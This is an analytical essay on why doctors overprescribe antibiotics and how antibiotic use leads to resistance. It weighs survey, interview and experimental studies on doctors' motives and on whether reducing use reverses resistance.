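Modlin (2024), in *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care*, argues that doctors would prescribe less if they weighed these harms properly, even without considering the community. Modlin's example is a patient in hospital with COVID-19. An antibiotic can help only if the patient also has a bacterial infection, and a meta-analysis found that an average of 7% of such patients had one. But in the first year of the pandemic, 50% to 90% of people admitted with COVID-19 received antibiotics.

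Modlin scores each outcome as a doctor treating that patient might:

| | Bacterial infection (7%) | No bacterial infection (93%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +100 | −20 | −11.6 |
| No antibiotic | −150 | +5 | −5.85 |

The expected score is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. For the antibiotic, that is 0.07 × 100 − 0.93 × 20 = −11.6. Withholding it scores higher, even though a missed infection is by far the worst outcome. The sum excludes harm to other people. The 5 points are for sparing this patient a resistant infection later.

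Modlin acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and the answer depends on them. With these scores, treatment becomes the better choice once the chance of a bacterial infection exceeds about 9%, which isn't much higher than 7%. The penalty of 20 points for side effects also looks too large. Modlin bases it on a study in which 20% of hospital patients who took an antibiotic had an adverse event. For the average penalty to be 20, each event would have to subtract 100 points, as much as treating a real bacterial infection adds. If each event subtracted 25 points instead, the average penalty would be 5 and the threshold would drop to about 4%.

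At that threshold, the doctor should treat the average hospital patient. The conclusion still holds for mild and moderate COVID-19, where only 1% to 3% of patients had a bacterial infection. The woman with the suspected kidney infection has a probability of bacterial infection well above both thresholds.

### Whether this is a tragedy of the commons

Many writers call the social dilemma over antibiotics a tragedy of the commons and compare it to overfishing, in which each person benefits from the fish they catch. Jamrozik and Heriot object that the many prescriptions with no benefit to the patient don't fit this pattern. Even when a patient does need treatment, they argue, the prescription usually covers too many kinds of bacteria or lasts too long, and the excess does the patient no good. They conclude that these prescriptions are a tragedy with a different structure, in which doctors are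 partly protecting themselves.

They also question how widely the harm spreads. If resistant bacteria seldom pass from one person to another, the people who take the most antibiotics suffer most of the consequences and aren't exploiting anyone else's restraint. Their use mainly reduces the chance that antibiotics will work for them later, rather than depleting a commons shared with others. How far this is true depends on the bacterium and the place.

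The objection is convincing for the 28% or so of prescriptions that do nothing for the patient, and for the needless extra days in many of the rest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Kim and colleagues found the highest prescribing rates for conditions that *sometimes* need an antibiotic, such as sore throats and sinus infections. Jamrozik and Heriot acknowledge that most resistance probably comes from treating mild illness, where the benefit can be small but real. A patient with strep has a one in six chance of feeling better sooner because of the drug, so a doctor loyal to that patient has reason to prescribe it, even if strangers bear some of the harm. With suspected sepsis, the conflict is over how broad a drug to use, and the patient has far more at stake.

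Modlin's approach can't resolve these cases either, because it gives doctors a reason to avoid prescriptions that are bad for the patient but not ones that are slightly good. Modlin accepts this, because asking doctors to put a patient at even slightly more risk for the community's sake clashes with their professional norms. The ethicist Michael Millar would reserve antibiotics for people who face a "substantial risk of irretrievable harm", meaning a risk greater than those we accept in daily life, such as the risk of driving a car. Under that rule, many people with strep throat would not get antibiotics. Modlin objects that a doctor who isn't sure of the diagnosis can't easily tell whether a patient faces that much risk.

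### What happens where doctors prescribe less

Gulliford and colleagues (2016) compared 610 British practices over ten years to see whether patients fared worse where doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics. In the quarter of practices that prescribed least, doctors gave antibiotics at a median of 38% of consultations for respiratory infections, compared with 65% in the quarter that prescribed most. Patients at the low-prescribing practices had more pneumonia, at 157 cases per 100,000 people a year compared with 119, and slightly more abscesses beside the tonsils. Mastoiditis, meningitis and brain abscesses were no more common.

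Gulliford and colleagues estimate that if an average practice of 7,000 patients lowered its prescribing rate for these infections by ten percentage points, over ten years it would write about 2,030 fewer prescriptions and see 11 more cases of pneumonia and one more abscess. That is one extra case of pneumonia for every 185 prescriptions avoided. If a tenth of those prescriptions would have caused side effects, about 200 patients would avoid a rash, vomiting or diarrhoea. Pneumonia is much worse than a rash, so today's patients as a group might be slightly better or slightly worse off.

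This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers compared practices rather than individual patients, so they couldn't tell whether the people who developed pneumonia had gone without antibiotics. They suggest that doctors who prescribe sparingly may be quicker to record "pneumonia" when they do prescribe, to justify the prescription. They also didn't track how ill these patients became or whether any died. Most such cases don't need hospital care and respond well to antibiotics, as long as the drugs keep working.

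A later study found no sign that lower prescribing led to more serious infections. Gulliford, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Serious bacterial infections and antibiotic prescribing in primary care*, counted 139,759 serious infections among 10.1 million patients. Practices with 20% higher prescribing had about 3% more of these infections, a difference that could be chance. But the count left out ordinary pneumonia, the main harm linked to lower prescribing in the 2016 study. About 30% of the infections counted were *C. difficile* and resistant infections, which antibiotics make more likely, so the harms and benefits of antibiotics could partly cancel out in the total. However, the researchers also looked at each type of infection separately and found little sign that higher prescribing prevented any of them.

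This result is compatible with the sepsis estimates. Only about 13% to 27% of people with sepsis, depending on age and sex, had seen a GP about a common infection in the previous month, so antibiotics could prevent many of those cases and barely change a practice's total number of sepsis cases.

Sweden's experience in the pandemic is weaker evidence for prescribing fewer antibiotics than it first appears. *Reduced dispensing of prescribed antibiotics during the Covid-19 pandemic* describes a very large fall in antibiotic use with no sign of more complications. But people were keeping their distance and catching fewer infections, so nobody needed most of the missing prescriptions.

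The risk of withholding an antibiotic is tiny for a child with a cough but considerable for a frail man of 85 with a urinary infection, and a single prescribing target for all patients would treat them alike. For some mild infections, doctors can lower the risk with a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the symptoms don't improve. For sore throats, this may prevent complications as well as immediate treatment does, according to research that Gulliford and colleagues cite.

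## Why doctors prescribe more than their patients need

Some British practices already prescribe fewer antibiotics at little risk to their patients, which suggests that many other doctors could too. Loyalty to the patient can explain some of the extra prescriptions, but a doctor might write the same ones because they fear a complaint, are running late or earn a share of the drug's price.

To tell these motives apart, researchers can ask doctors for their reasons, or they can change one thing about the consultation and see whether prescribing changes. Asking is easier, but doctors may not know their own reasons, and they may cite concern for the patient because it is the most respectable reason to give.

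### Concern for the patient

In 2000, a team led by the physician Joshua Metlay asked 1,600 American doctors how they would treat a 55-year-old man with uncomplicated pneumonia who could stay at home. *Tensions in Antibiotic Prescribing* (Metlay, 2002) reports that 829 replied, about half of them infectious disease specialists. The doctors ranked seven considerations in choosing a drug, with its effectiveness, the severity of the illness and their own experience with the drug at the top. They ranked the risk of adding to resistance last, although 82% of the generalists and 94% of the specialists called resistance a major public health problem.

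The specialists presumably knew the most about resistance, but they were more likely than the generalists to prefer levofloxacin to erythromycin. Levofloxacin was a newer, broader-spectrum drug that few bacteria resisted at the time, while erythromycin was an older drug that national guidelines still recommended. Doctors who stressed society's interests preferred levofloxacin less strongly than those who stressed the patient's.

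That is roughly what one would expect from doctors who put the patient first. But the man in the survey had pneumonia and needed some antibiotic, so the answers help explain why doctors choose broad drugs over narrow ones, not why they prescribe antibiotics for colds.

Hospital doctors describe the same conflict in interviews. *Understanding the complexities of antibiotic prescribing behaviour in acute hospitals* (Wojcik, Ring and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies of 336 doctors in seven countries. Most of the doctors took resistance seriously in principle but saw it as a distant threat, and they accepted some overuse to protect the patient in front of them. For *Factors Affecting Antibiotic Prescription among Hospital Physicians in a Low-Antimicrobial-Resistance Country* (2022), Christensen, Haug and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors at a Norwegian hospital. One described giving a broad-spectrum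 drug to an old patient with dementia who hadn't improved on other antibiotics. The doctor felt this was wrong but saw no alternative.

People usually describe the choice that harms the group in a social dilemma as selfish. Krockow, Tarrant and Colman (2021) think the word may not suit antibiotic prescribing, because most doctors are trying to help their patients. The doctor with the dementia patient, for example, does not seem selfish.

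Yet this concern for patients is selective. Wojcik and colleagues found that doctors tended to disregard the risks overprescribing poses to the patient, and English GPs prescribe almost as often to low-risk patients as to high-risk ones. A doctor moved only by the patient's interests would worry about *C. difficile* as well as a missed infection, and would prescribe much less often to low-risk patients.

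### Fear of blame

One reason doctors worry more about a missed infection is that other people will notice it. A Norwegian doctor told Christensen and colleagues about the fear that a patient sent home without antibiotics would come back sicker, "and you will be asked why you didn't continue antibiotics". The doctor was worried about having to defend the decision as well as about the patient.

Junior hospital doctors seem especially exposed to pressure to prescribe. In the studies that Wojcik and colleagues combined, juniors said colleagues treated them as incompetent when they decided against antibiotics, while doctors seldom got credit for restraint. Juniors often had to start treatment alone at night or at weekends, but they were reluctant to stop a drug that a senior colleague had started. They also rarely found out what happened to the patient later, so they had little chance to learn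 that a prescription had been unnecessary.

Doctors in public and private hospitals also mentioned complaints and lawsuits. Chinese clinicians in *A qualitative study of the factors impacting implementation* gave a similar reason for not shortening treatment when guidelines advised it. They feared that the patient would get worse and that they would then face legal or administrative trouble.

Doctors' fears for their patients and for themselves usually lead to the same prescription, so interviews can't show how much each contributes. A better test would be to reduce doctors' legal liability while the medical risks stayed the same, because if prescribing then fell, fear of blame must have mattered. The motive is clearer when a junior doctor continues a senior's needless antibiotic, since doing so protects the junior's standing and does nothing for the patient.

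### What patients expect

Doctors often blame patient demand for overprescribing, and more than 80% of the respondents in Metlay's survey agreed that it was a major reason. But Jeffrey Linder, an American primary care doctor who studies antibiotic use, says in CIDRAP's *Survey highlights stewardship barriers in primary care* that "doctors are terrible at knowing which patients actually want antibiotics." He thinks the great majority want to know what is wrong and how long it will last. One of the Chinese clinicians said that patients who do ask for antibiotics readily accept a refusal once the doctor has talked to them.

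A doctor's belief about what a patient wants can affect prescribing even if the belief is false. *Willful ignorance in the context of antibiotic prescribing* (Schneider, Sirota and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Sirota and others in which pressure from patients led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics without making them think a bacterial infection was more likely. The increase therefore can't be explained by patients seeming more ill when they ask for antibiotics.

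A doctor's duty to serve a patient's interests does not require granting every request, although giving in can look like loyalty. Some doctors admit that they also give in for their own comfort. One GP in *Infectious disease management in primary care* first mentioned wanting to satisfy people, then wondered whether the real reason was "this discomfort you don't want to have".

### Lack of time, and habit

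The Norwegian doctors talked most about work pressure. Nurses needed beds, and the doctors saw the queue in the emergency room. One said the constant demand to discharge patients made doctors readier to use broader drugs. Another said the hospital switched patients from penicillin to cefotaxime, a broader antibiotic, on Fridays because there were fewer staff at weekends.

The Friday switch to a broad drug is hard to call disloyal, because it may be the safer choice when there are too few nurses to notice a patient getting worse. The excess use then comes from how the hospital is staffed, and lecturing doctors about resistance won't change the staffing. Time pressure reflects less well on doctors in the emergency department described in *Determinants of antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections*, where some weighed the length of the queue against the time needed to explain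 why an antibiotic wouldn't help.

The Norwegian evidence is thin, because Christensen and colleagues interviewed doctors at only one hospital, and the lead researcher already knew most of them. The researchers also acknowledge that time pressure did not feature prominently in two recent reviews of doctors' prescribing decisions. They suspect this is because the reviews focused on how doctors think and so gave less attention to working conditions.

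Habit is even harder to study by asking doctors about it. Metlay's respondents did rank previous experience with a drug among their top three considerations, and the hospital interviews include accounts of junior doctors picking up their seniors' preferences. But a habit can begin as a sensible response to one patient and continue with patients who don't need the drug, and the doctor may still sincerely give the original reason for it.

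### Income from selling drugs

Financial motives are easier to test. In *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (2012), Currie, Lin and Meng sent trained students to Chinese hospitals to pose as patients with mild flu-like symptoms that did not call for antibiotics. Chinese hospitals sold most patients their drugs and could add 15% to the price. Drug sales brought in over half of hospital revenue, and doctors' bonuses often depended on the revenue they generated. Some doctors also took payments from drug companies, sometimes up to 20% of the value of a prescription.

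Five students visited each hospital. One followed a standard script, and the others each departed from it in one planned way:

| What the patient did | Share given an antibiotic |
|---|---|
| Followed the standard script | 63% |
| Gave the doctor a small gift | 50% |
| Showed knowledge of proper antibiotic use | 43% |
| Said they would buy any drugs elsewhere | 12% |
| Showed knowledge and said they would buy elsewhere | 8% |

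The gift tested what doctors thought their patients wanted. A doctor who receives a present, even a pen, will probably want to return the favour. If doctors had believed that patients wanted antibiotics, or that antibiotics would do them good, the gift should have led to more prescriptions. It led to fewer, which suggests that many doctors knew they were not doing patients a favour by prescribing antibiotics.

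Prescribing fell very sharply when patients said they would buy the drugs elsewhere, but the doctor's lost income may not be the only reason. The remark may also have made patients seem short of money or not very interested in medicine. Yet prescribing fell far less when students showed knowledge, which signalled much more directly that they didn't want needless antibiotics. Currie and colleagues also report that service got significantly worse when the patient planned to buy elsewhere. Some doctors may have lost interest in the patient when they lost the sale, which would not be evidence of loyalty.

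Patients' expectations may still affect prescribing. The experiment's fall of 20 percentage points is substantial, and it agrees with an earlier experiment, *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, in which pairs of simulated patients visited the same doctor and only one showed knowledge of antibiotics. Currie and colleagues concede that the earlier result had another possible explanation, that doctors assume patients want antibiotics unless they say otherwise. Knowledge may also protect patients because doctors find it harder to sell a useless drug to someone who knows it is useless.

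Accounts of this research give different figures. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review, reports a fall from 85% to 14% when the financial incentive was removed, citing the published research by Currie and colleagues. On either set of figures, loyalty to the patient is unlikely to have been the main motive in these hospitals, because a doctor who thought the patient needed an antibiotic would have recommended one regardless of where the patient planned to buy it.

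Financial incentives have also influenced prescribing elsewhere. Currie and colleagues cite Iizuka's study of Japan, where the size of the markup doctors could charge influenced which drugs they prescribed. *Antibiotic prescribing behavior among physicians* reports that payments from drug companies can have a similar effect in poorer countries, and also lists poor knowledge of prescribing guidelines as a cause of overprescribing.

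China introduced a policy in 2009 to remove the profit on drug sales. But clinics could still charge for giving injections, as *Antibiotic Prescription Patterns for Acute Respiratory Infections in Rural Primary Healthcare Settings* points out, and the government subsidy did not fully make up for the lost markup. In the rural clinics described in *Prevalence, drivers and surveillance of antibiotic resistance and antibiotic use*, 88% of 1,123 patients got antibiotics, and over 40% of the prescriptions were for intravenous use. This fits the incentive to inject, though doctors or patients may also believe that a drip works better. The reforms mostly left out private clinics, many of which charge nothing for a consultation and depend on sales for their income, according to *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*.

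### Diagnostic error

Danish GPs earn nothing from the drugs they prescribe, since patients buy them from a pharmacy, but they still prescribe antibiotics to many people who don't have a bacterial infection. Ribers and Ullrich examined 36,972 consultations for suspected urinary infections at 175 Danish clinics (*Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, 2023). In each case the GP sent a urine sample to a laboratory but had to decide on treatment before the result arrived about three days later. The GPs wrote 14,359 prescriptions at these first visits, 39% of them for patients whose samples turned out not to contain significant bacteria.

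A GP could prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic by misjudging the chance of a bacterial infection, or by judging it correctly and treating a patient with a low chance anyway. Ribers and Ullrich built a model to separate the two. In the model, immediate treatment of a bacterial infection is worth 1 to the patient, and the doctor subtracts β from the value of each prescription to account for antibiotic resistance. If the chance of a bacterial infection is *p*, the expected benefit of treatment is also *p*, so the doctor prescribes when *p* is greater than β. Doctors with a higher β prescribe less, ranging from treating everybody when β is 0 to treating nobody when it is 1.

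The researchers estimated β for each clinic, along with how well its doctors could tell infected patients from the rest. The average β was 0.43, so a typical doctor would prescribe once the chance of a bacterial infection seemed higher than 43%. These doctors appear to have given resistance far more weight than the American doctors who ranked it last. But the model uses a single term for all the downsides of prescribing, so β probably also includes worries about side effects or a dislike of giving drugs, while fear of a complaint would lower it.

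Ribers and Ullrich then simulated what would happen if doctors received a computer's prediction of each patient's risk, based on records such as age and past prescriptions, or if they gave slightly more weight to resistance:

| Simulated change | All prescriptions | Prescriptions without bacterial infection | Bacterial infections treated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | +3.5% | −3.9% | +8.3% |
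| More weight on resistance | −8.1% | −11.8% | −5.7% |
| Both | −8.1% | −20.6% | No change |

When only their predictions improve, the simulated doctors prescribe more antibiotics, because they find additional patients who need treatment. A doctor loyal to each patient would do the same. So although diagnostic error wastes a lot of antibiotics, correcting it wouldn't necessarily lower the total prescribed. Asking doctors to worry more about resistance does lower the total, but it leaves more infected patients waiting for lab results before treatment.

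These are simulations, and real doctors might ignore or distrust the predictions. The data also cover only patients whose urine the GP sent for testing. Error could matter more for coughs and sore throats, where GPs rarely get a laboratory result. In the rural Chinese clinics, doctors were no more likely to prescribe for a respiratory infection when disease-causing bacteria were present. They prescribed more to patients who had been ill for longer or had a sore throat.

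### Choosing not to find out

Some doctors may prefer not to know whether an antibiotic is needed. Schneider and colleagues tested this idea with a game played for real money. They recruited 698 health professionals in Britain and the United States through an online panel. About 31% were doctors and the rest nurses, and 56% could prescribe antibiotics in their current job.

Each participant imagined a patient with signs of an infection that might or might not be bacterial, and chose between prescribing at once and holding back. The choice decided how much money the participant and another person, who played the patient, would receive:

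| | Bacterial infection unlikely | Bacterial infection likely |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe at once | Professional £7, patient £1 | Professional £7, patient £5 |
| Hold back | Professional £5, patient £5 | Professional £5, patient £1 |

The extra £2 for prescribing stood for benefits such as meeting the patient's expectations and protecting the professional's reputation. The researchers paid out on a randomly chosen tenth of the decisions.

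One group knew from the start that a bacterial infection was unlikely and could see all the payments. Everybody else saw only their own payments and knew that the two situations were equally likely. Before choosing, they could find out free of charge which situation they were in.

Of the participants given full information, 24% prescribed at once. In the group for whom it was hidden, 34% chose not to look at it, and 57% of those who didn't look prescribed at once. Schneider and colleagues conclude that some professionals avoid information so that they can prescribe with a clearer conscience.

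The gap between 24% and 57% probably overstates the effect of hiding the information, because people who don't look may already care less about the patient. A fairer comparison includes everyone in the hidden-information group whose patient was unlikely to have a bacterial infection, whether they looked or not. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about half of them prescribed immediately. That is still twice the share with full information, and since people were assigned to the groups at random, hiding the information seems to have changed their choices.

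It is less clear that ignorance was the reason. Of the 148 people who looked and learned that a bacterial infection was unlikely, 42% prescribed anyway. They had the same information as the first group but acted on it less often. Schneider and colleagues had instead predicted that people who chose to look would be more considerate. They suggest that health professionals may look out of professional routine rather than concern for the patient. Seeing their own payments first may also have focused people's attention on the money.

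The prescribers who never looked also have a partial excuse. Either choice gave the patient £3 on average, so prescribing blindly gained the professional £2 at no expected cost to the patient. But their refusal to look is difficult to defend, because looking was free. In a clinic, finding out takes time and money, so doctors have a better excuse.

In a second experiment, 150 of the same professionals played again, but now each decision to prescribe at once cost every player £0.02, to represent resistance. If all 150 prescribed, each would lose £3, more than the £2 each gained by prescribing. But each professional still did better by prescribing, whatever the others did.

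Prescribing fell sharply. Only 12% of those with full information prescribed at once, compared with 24% of those who chose not to look, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .210). When Schneider and colleagues asked for reasons, 54 people cited responsibility to society, the most common answer, and 23 cited concern for the patient. The new rule barely changed anyone's payments, so the reminder that others would suffer seems to have mattered more than the cost. However, every player in the second experiment saw the reminder, so the researchers had no comparison group that played again without it. The professionals who came back had also been more restrained with full information the first time than those who didn't.

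The game has a basic problem as a test of loyalty. When a bacterial infection is unlikely, prescribing at once gains the professional £2 and costs the patient £4, so a doctor loyal to the patient would never do it. The game therefore models a doctor who benefits at the patient's expense, not one who helps the patient at the expense of strangers. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that in the first experiment they included the harm to society in the patient's payment. The second experiment does contain a conflict between the patient and society, since prescribing for a likely bacterial infection helps the patient and slightly harms everyone else. But the main analysis leaves out the participants who looked and found that a bacterial infection was likely.

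### How far to trust doctors' own accounts

Pew Charitable Trusts' *National Survey Reveals Barriers to Outpatient Antibiotic Stewardship Efforts* describes a 2018 survey of 1,550 American primary care doctors that Pew ran with the AMA. According to CIDRAP, 91% agreed that inappropriate prescribing was a problem in outpatient care, but only 37% saw overprescribing as a problem in their own practice. Sixty percent thought they prescribed better than their peers. In 2000, Metlay similarly found that only 36% of the generalists and 22% of the specialists surveyed agreed that they personally prescribed too many antibiotics.

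Linder attributes doctors' failure to recognise their own overprescribing partly to the common belief that one is better than average, and partly to the fact that they decide one patient at a time. Each patient has some feature that seems to justify an antibiotic, so the doctor never sees the total as excessive. Doctors who don't recognise the excess can't be expected to explain it accurately. Their interviews, though good evidence of what they feel during a consultation, don't reliably show how many prescriptions each feeling produces.

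The evidence that loyalty leads doctors to overprescribe comes almost entirely from what doctors say, as does the interview and survey evidence for blame, lack of time and habit. Any of these could still be a large cause. Income has much stronger support, because Currie and colleagues changed what doctors stood to earn and found that actual prescribing fell sharply, but that result applies only where doctors or their employers profit from the sale. Patients' expectations have some experimental support, because a few words from the patient changed what similar doctors did. The evidence on diagnostic error comes from real decisions and laboratory results, but the split between error and preference depends on a model.

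In a country like Denmark, where doctors don't profit from prescriptions, loyalty is a more plausible motive, at least for antibiotics that may help the patient. If doctors' self-image helps sustain useless prescribing, evidence about their own prescribing may do more good than another appeal to conscience. In the Pew survey, 70% said they would respond to a letter from the state health department saying they prescribed more than other practices nearby. Researchers have tested this approach in trials.

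## How antibiotic use turns into resistance, and what it costs others

An antibiotic has the same effect on a patient's bacteria whatever the doctor's reason for prescribing it. For the 70-year-old woman's broad-spectrum course to harm a stranger, resistant bacteria have to become more common in her body, persist there, spread to someone else and make that person ill. Most courses probably don't lead to all four steps.

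### From one course to a stranger's infection

The process usually starts with bystander selection, in which an antibiotic favors resistant strains of bacteria it wasn't prescribed to treat. *Estimating the proportion of bystander selection for antibiotic resistance* (2018) examined American outpatients' exposures for nine species of bacteria that can cause disease but that people also carry harmlessly. For eight of them, over 80% of exposures to antibiotics came when doctors were treating something else. Vaccinating people against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia and ear infections, therefore prevents nearly as large a share of *E. coli*'s exposures as of pneumococcus's own, because fewer people fall ill and doctors prescribe fewer courses. Among young children in poor countries, *Frequency of bystander exposure to antibiotics for enteropathogenic bacteria among young children*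 similarly attributes the largest share of gut bacteria's exposures to treatment for respiratory infections.

Exposure doesn't always produce resistance. If the woman has no resistant bacteria in her gut, the drug has nothing to select unless a mutation or a new gene arises during treatment. The health risk also depends on which species becomes resistant. Morley, Woods and Read (2019), in *Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance*, point out that resistance in untargeted bacteria threatens health when those bacteria are a source of later infections, and that nobody has measured most of these risks.

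The rise in resistant bacteria after antibiotic treatment often fades. *Resistance decay in individuals after antibiotic exposure in primary care* (Bakhit, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies of nearly 18,000 people, mostly children. A week after a penicillin, the odds that a person's pneumococci were resistant were 4.2 times as high as before treatment. After a month they were 1.7 times as high. If 20% of carriers had a resistant strain before treatment, about 51% would have one after a week and 30% after a month. Macrolides, the family that includes erythromycin and azithromycin, had a longer effect. In one randomised trial, a single course kept resistance above the level in the placebo group for more than three months.

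These figures include only people who still carried the bacterium, so they can be misleading about the danger to others. Suppose 50 of 100 children carry pneumococcus, and 10 of the 50 have a resistant strain. If treatment clears the bacterium from 30 of the children with susceptible strains, the resistant share rises from 20% to 50%, but still only 10 children can pass on a resistant strain. The risk to strangers rises only if the resistant strain then multiplies or spreads to some of the children whose pneumococci the drug cleared.

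Whether resistance spreads from treated communities to untreated ones is the least certain part of how antibiotic use harms others. Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin*, looked for this spread in a trial in Niger that gave children under five azithromycin twice a year in 303 villages and a placebo in 291 others. The wider trial found 14% fewer child deaths with azithromycin. Researchers measured resistance genes in rectal swabs from children in 30 further villages, half of which got the drug. After two years, macrolide-resistance genes had increased sharply in the treated villages but stayed at their starting level in the placebo villages, regardless of how much azithromycin the surrounding villages had received.

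The trial assigned villages to the drug at random, so this is better evidence than most. But with only 15 placebo villages, it could have missed a fair amount of spread. The researchers estimate that 5,000 extra doses within 10 kilometres could be associated with anything from an 80% fall in resistance genes to a near doubling.

Bacteria presumably spread more easily within a village than between villages. *Assessment of Spillover of Antimicrobial Resistance to Untreated Children 7–12 Years Old* uses swabs from 1,103 untreated older children in the same trial. Macrolide resistance was 3.4 percentage points more common among them in villages where younger children took azithromycin, but the uncertainty range ran from 4.1 points lower to 10.8 points higher. Two years of data from rural Niger also can't show what happens in a crowded hospital, or in a city over several decades.

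A resistant strain that reaches a new person usually does no harm unless it gets into the bladder, lungs or blood. When it does, an earlier sample can help predict resistance. Balfour, Barclay and colleagues, in *Risk factors for antimicrobial resistance in patients with Escherichia coli bacteraemia*, studied *E. coli* that had reached the blood after a urinary infection. The strongest predictor of resistance to trimethoprim, an old and cheap drug for bladder infections, was a previous urine sample with trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli*. Another drug will often still work, and the harm then comes from the time the patient spends on the wrong one. This delay matters little in a bladder infection but a great deal in sepsis.

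### Does more use mean more resistance?

Antibiotic use leads to resistance in the people who take the drugs. A 2014 meta-analysis, which *Uses of mathematical modeling to estimate the impact of mass drug administration* summarises, found a positive association between use and resistance in 67% of 243 studies. Many such studies can't rule out another cause, because people who take a lot of antibiotics are often ill and spend time in hospitals, where they can catch resistant bacteria anyway. Randomised trials of macrolides avoid this problem and still show a clear effect.

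The evidence from comparing countries is weaker. *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* (Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) compared antibiotic consumption with resistance in 44 countries. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.27 for *E. coli* and 0.52 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that mostly infects people who are already ill. Squaring these correlations shows that consumption is associated with 7% of the variation in resistance between countries for *E. coli* and 27% for *Pseudomonas*. The *E. coli* result could be due to chance (p = .07).

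In 2018, Collignon and colleagues reported that resistance was lower in countries with better governance and better infrastructure, including sanitation. Once their analysis accounted for these factors, antibiotic consumption no longer had a significant relationship with resistance. They concluded that the spread of resistant bacteria matters more than the amount of antibiotics people take. A regional study in coastal Ecuador, *In-roads to the spread of antibiotic resistance*, is consistent with this. Resistant *E. coli* were more common in villages along the road than in remote ones, although people in both used antibiotics about equally.

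Comparisons between countries are poor at detecting the effect of antibiotic use on resistance, so they don't show that use is harmless. A country's total use combines drugs that select strongly for resistance with drugs that hardly do, and this year's resistance partly reflects what people took years ago.

People who have recently taken antibiotics are more likely both to carry resistant bacteria and to fall ill with them. *Global prevalence of antibiotic resistance in paediatric urinary tract infections* reports that, in children with urinary infections, the odds of resistance were about eight times as high if the child had taken an antibiotic in the previous month, and about three times as high if the child had taken one in the previous three months. *Impact of Prior Antibiotic Use in Primary Care on Escherichia coli Resistance*, a study in Italy, links infections with cephalosporin-resistant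 *E. coli* to antibiotics taken up to five years earlier. The risk was highest for antibiotics taken in the past 12 months.

This gives some support to Jamrozik and Heriot's suggestion that users bear much of the harm themselves. But even if users face a high risk, everyone else can still suffer a lot of harm. Suppose 30% of people took an antibiotic in the past year, and this tripled their risk of a resistant infection. They would have 56% of all resistant infections, and people who took nothing would have the other 44%. Many users must also have caught their resistant strain from somebody else before the drug favoured it. So the harm falls on both groups, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

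### Whether less use reverses resistance

If use drives resistance, one might expect resistance to fall when doctors stop using a drug. Three well-known cases gave three different results.

In the early 1990s, Finnish authorities advised doctors to use fewer macrolides because group A streptococci were increasingly resistant to erythromycin. Seppälä and colleagues described the outcome in 1997. In Kronoberg County, Sweden, researchers ran an experiment with trimethoprim, which Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) describe in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Doctors in Britain had largely abandoned sulphonamides, an older family of drugs, by the end of the 1990s. The review *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* gives the British figures.

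| Place and drug | Fall in use | Period | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, macrolides | About 43% | Cut in 1991–92, resistance followed to 1996 | Group A streptococci: fell from 16.5% to 8.6% |
| Kronoberg, trimethoprim | 85% | 2004–2006 | *E. coli*: hardly changed |
| Britain, sulphonamides | 97% | 1991–1999 | *E. coli* in London: rose from 39.2% to 45.8% |

Finland's cut in use was the smallest, but it was the only one followed by a clear fall in resistance. The same review describes a theory that resistance appears once a population's use of a drug passes a threshold, so doctors might have to halve their prescribing to reverse it. These cases don't fit that theory well, because Finland cut its use by less than half, while Kronoberg and Britain cut theirs by far more.

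One reason resistance reverses slowly is that it may put bacteria at very little disadvantage. When no drug is present, a resistance trait can make a bacterium grow more slowly than its competitors, a disadvantage biologists call a fitness cost. *Resistance diagnostics as a public health tool to combat antibiotic resistance* cites average fitness costs of 21% for resistance in a bacterium's main DNA and 9% for resistance on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. These figures are based on laboratory growth rates, so fitness costs outside the laboratory could be quite different.

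While a drug is in wide use, the benefit of resisting it easily outweighs disadvantages like these. In an example from the same work, an infection lasts about ten days without treatment and five with it. The drug doesn't shorten infections with a resistant strain, so that strain has twice as long to spread. Resistance would have to halve the strain's rate of spread to cancel that advantage.

When antibiotic use stops, resistance declines only if resistant strains spread less well than susceptible ones. If resistant strains reach 9% fewer new people in each two-month round of spread, the ratio of resistant to susceptible strains halves in a little over a year. If they reach only 1% fewer, halving takes more than 11 years. In Kronoberg, researchers found no detectable fitness disadvantage from trimethoprim resistance, according to a One Health Trust summary (2010), so two years was probably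 far too short for resistance to fall much.

The other reason is that bacteria often carry several resistance genes together. Of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* that Brolund and colleagues examined, 78% also resisted ampicillin, and 85% carried integrons, stretches of DNA that can collect several resistance genes. *Use of other antimicrobial drugs is associated with trimethoprim resistance* reports that, in another group of patients, 86.3% of trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted amoxicillin, compared with 26.5% of the other *E. coli*. A doctor who prescribes amoxicillin for a child's ear infection may therefore help keep trimethoprim resistance common, even if nobody in the county takes trimethoprim any more. Strama, Sweden's programme against antibiotic resistance, gave both explanations when it announced the Kronoberg results (2007).

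Linked genes may also help explain why Finland did better. Group A streptococci have never become resistant to penicillin, so doctors who replaced a macrolide with penicillin were using a drug that kills macrolide-resistant and susceptible strains equally well. But Finland had no comparison group, and streptococcus strains become more or less common for reasons unrelated to antibiotic use, so the cut in use may not explain all of the improvement.

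More recent figures from Denmark are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Antibiotic treatment and antimicrobial resistance in urinary tract infections* reports that resistance to trimethoprim and three other urinary antibiotics fell between 2018 and 2023 in *E. coli* from patients aged 70 and over. The data came from routine samples, not an experiment, and laboratories analysed 34.7% more *E. coli* samples in 2023 than in 2018. If doctors had begun to test milder cases, the resistant share would have fallen without any change in the bacteria.

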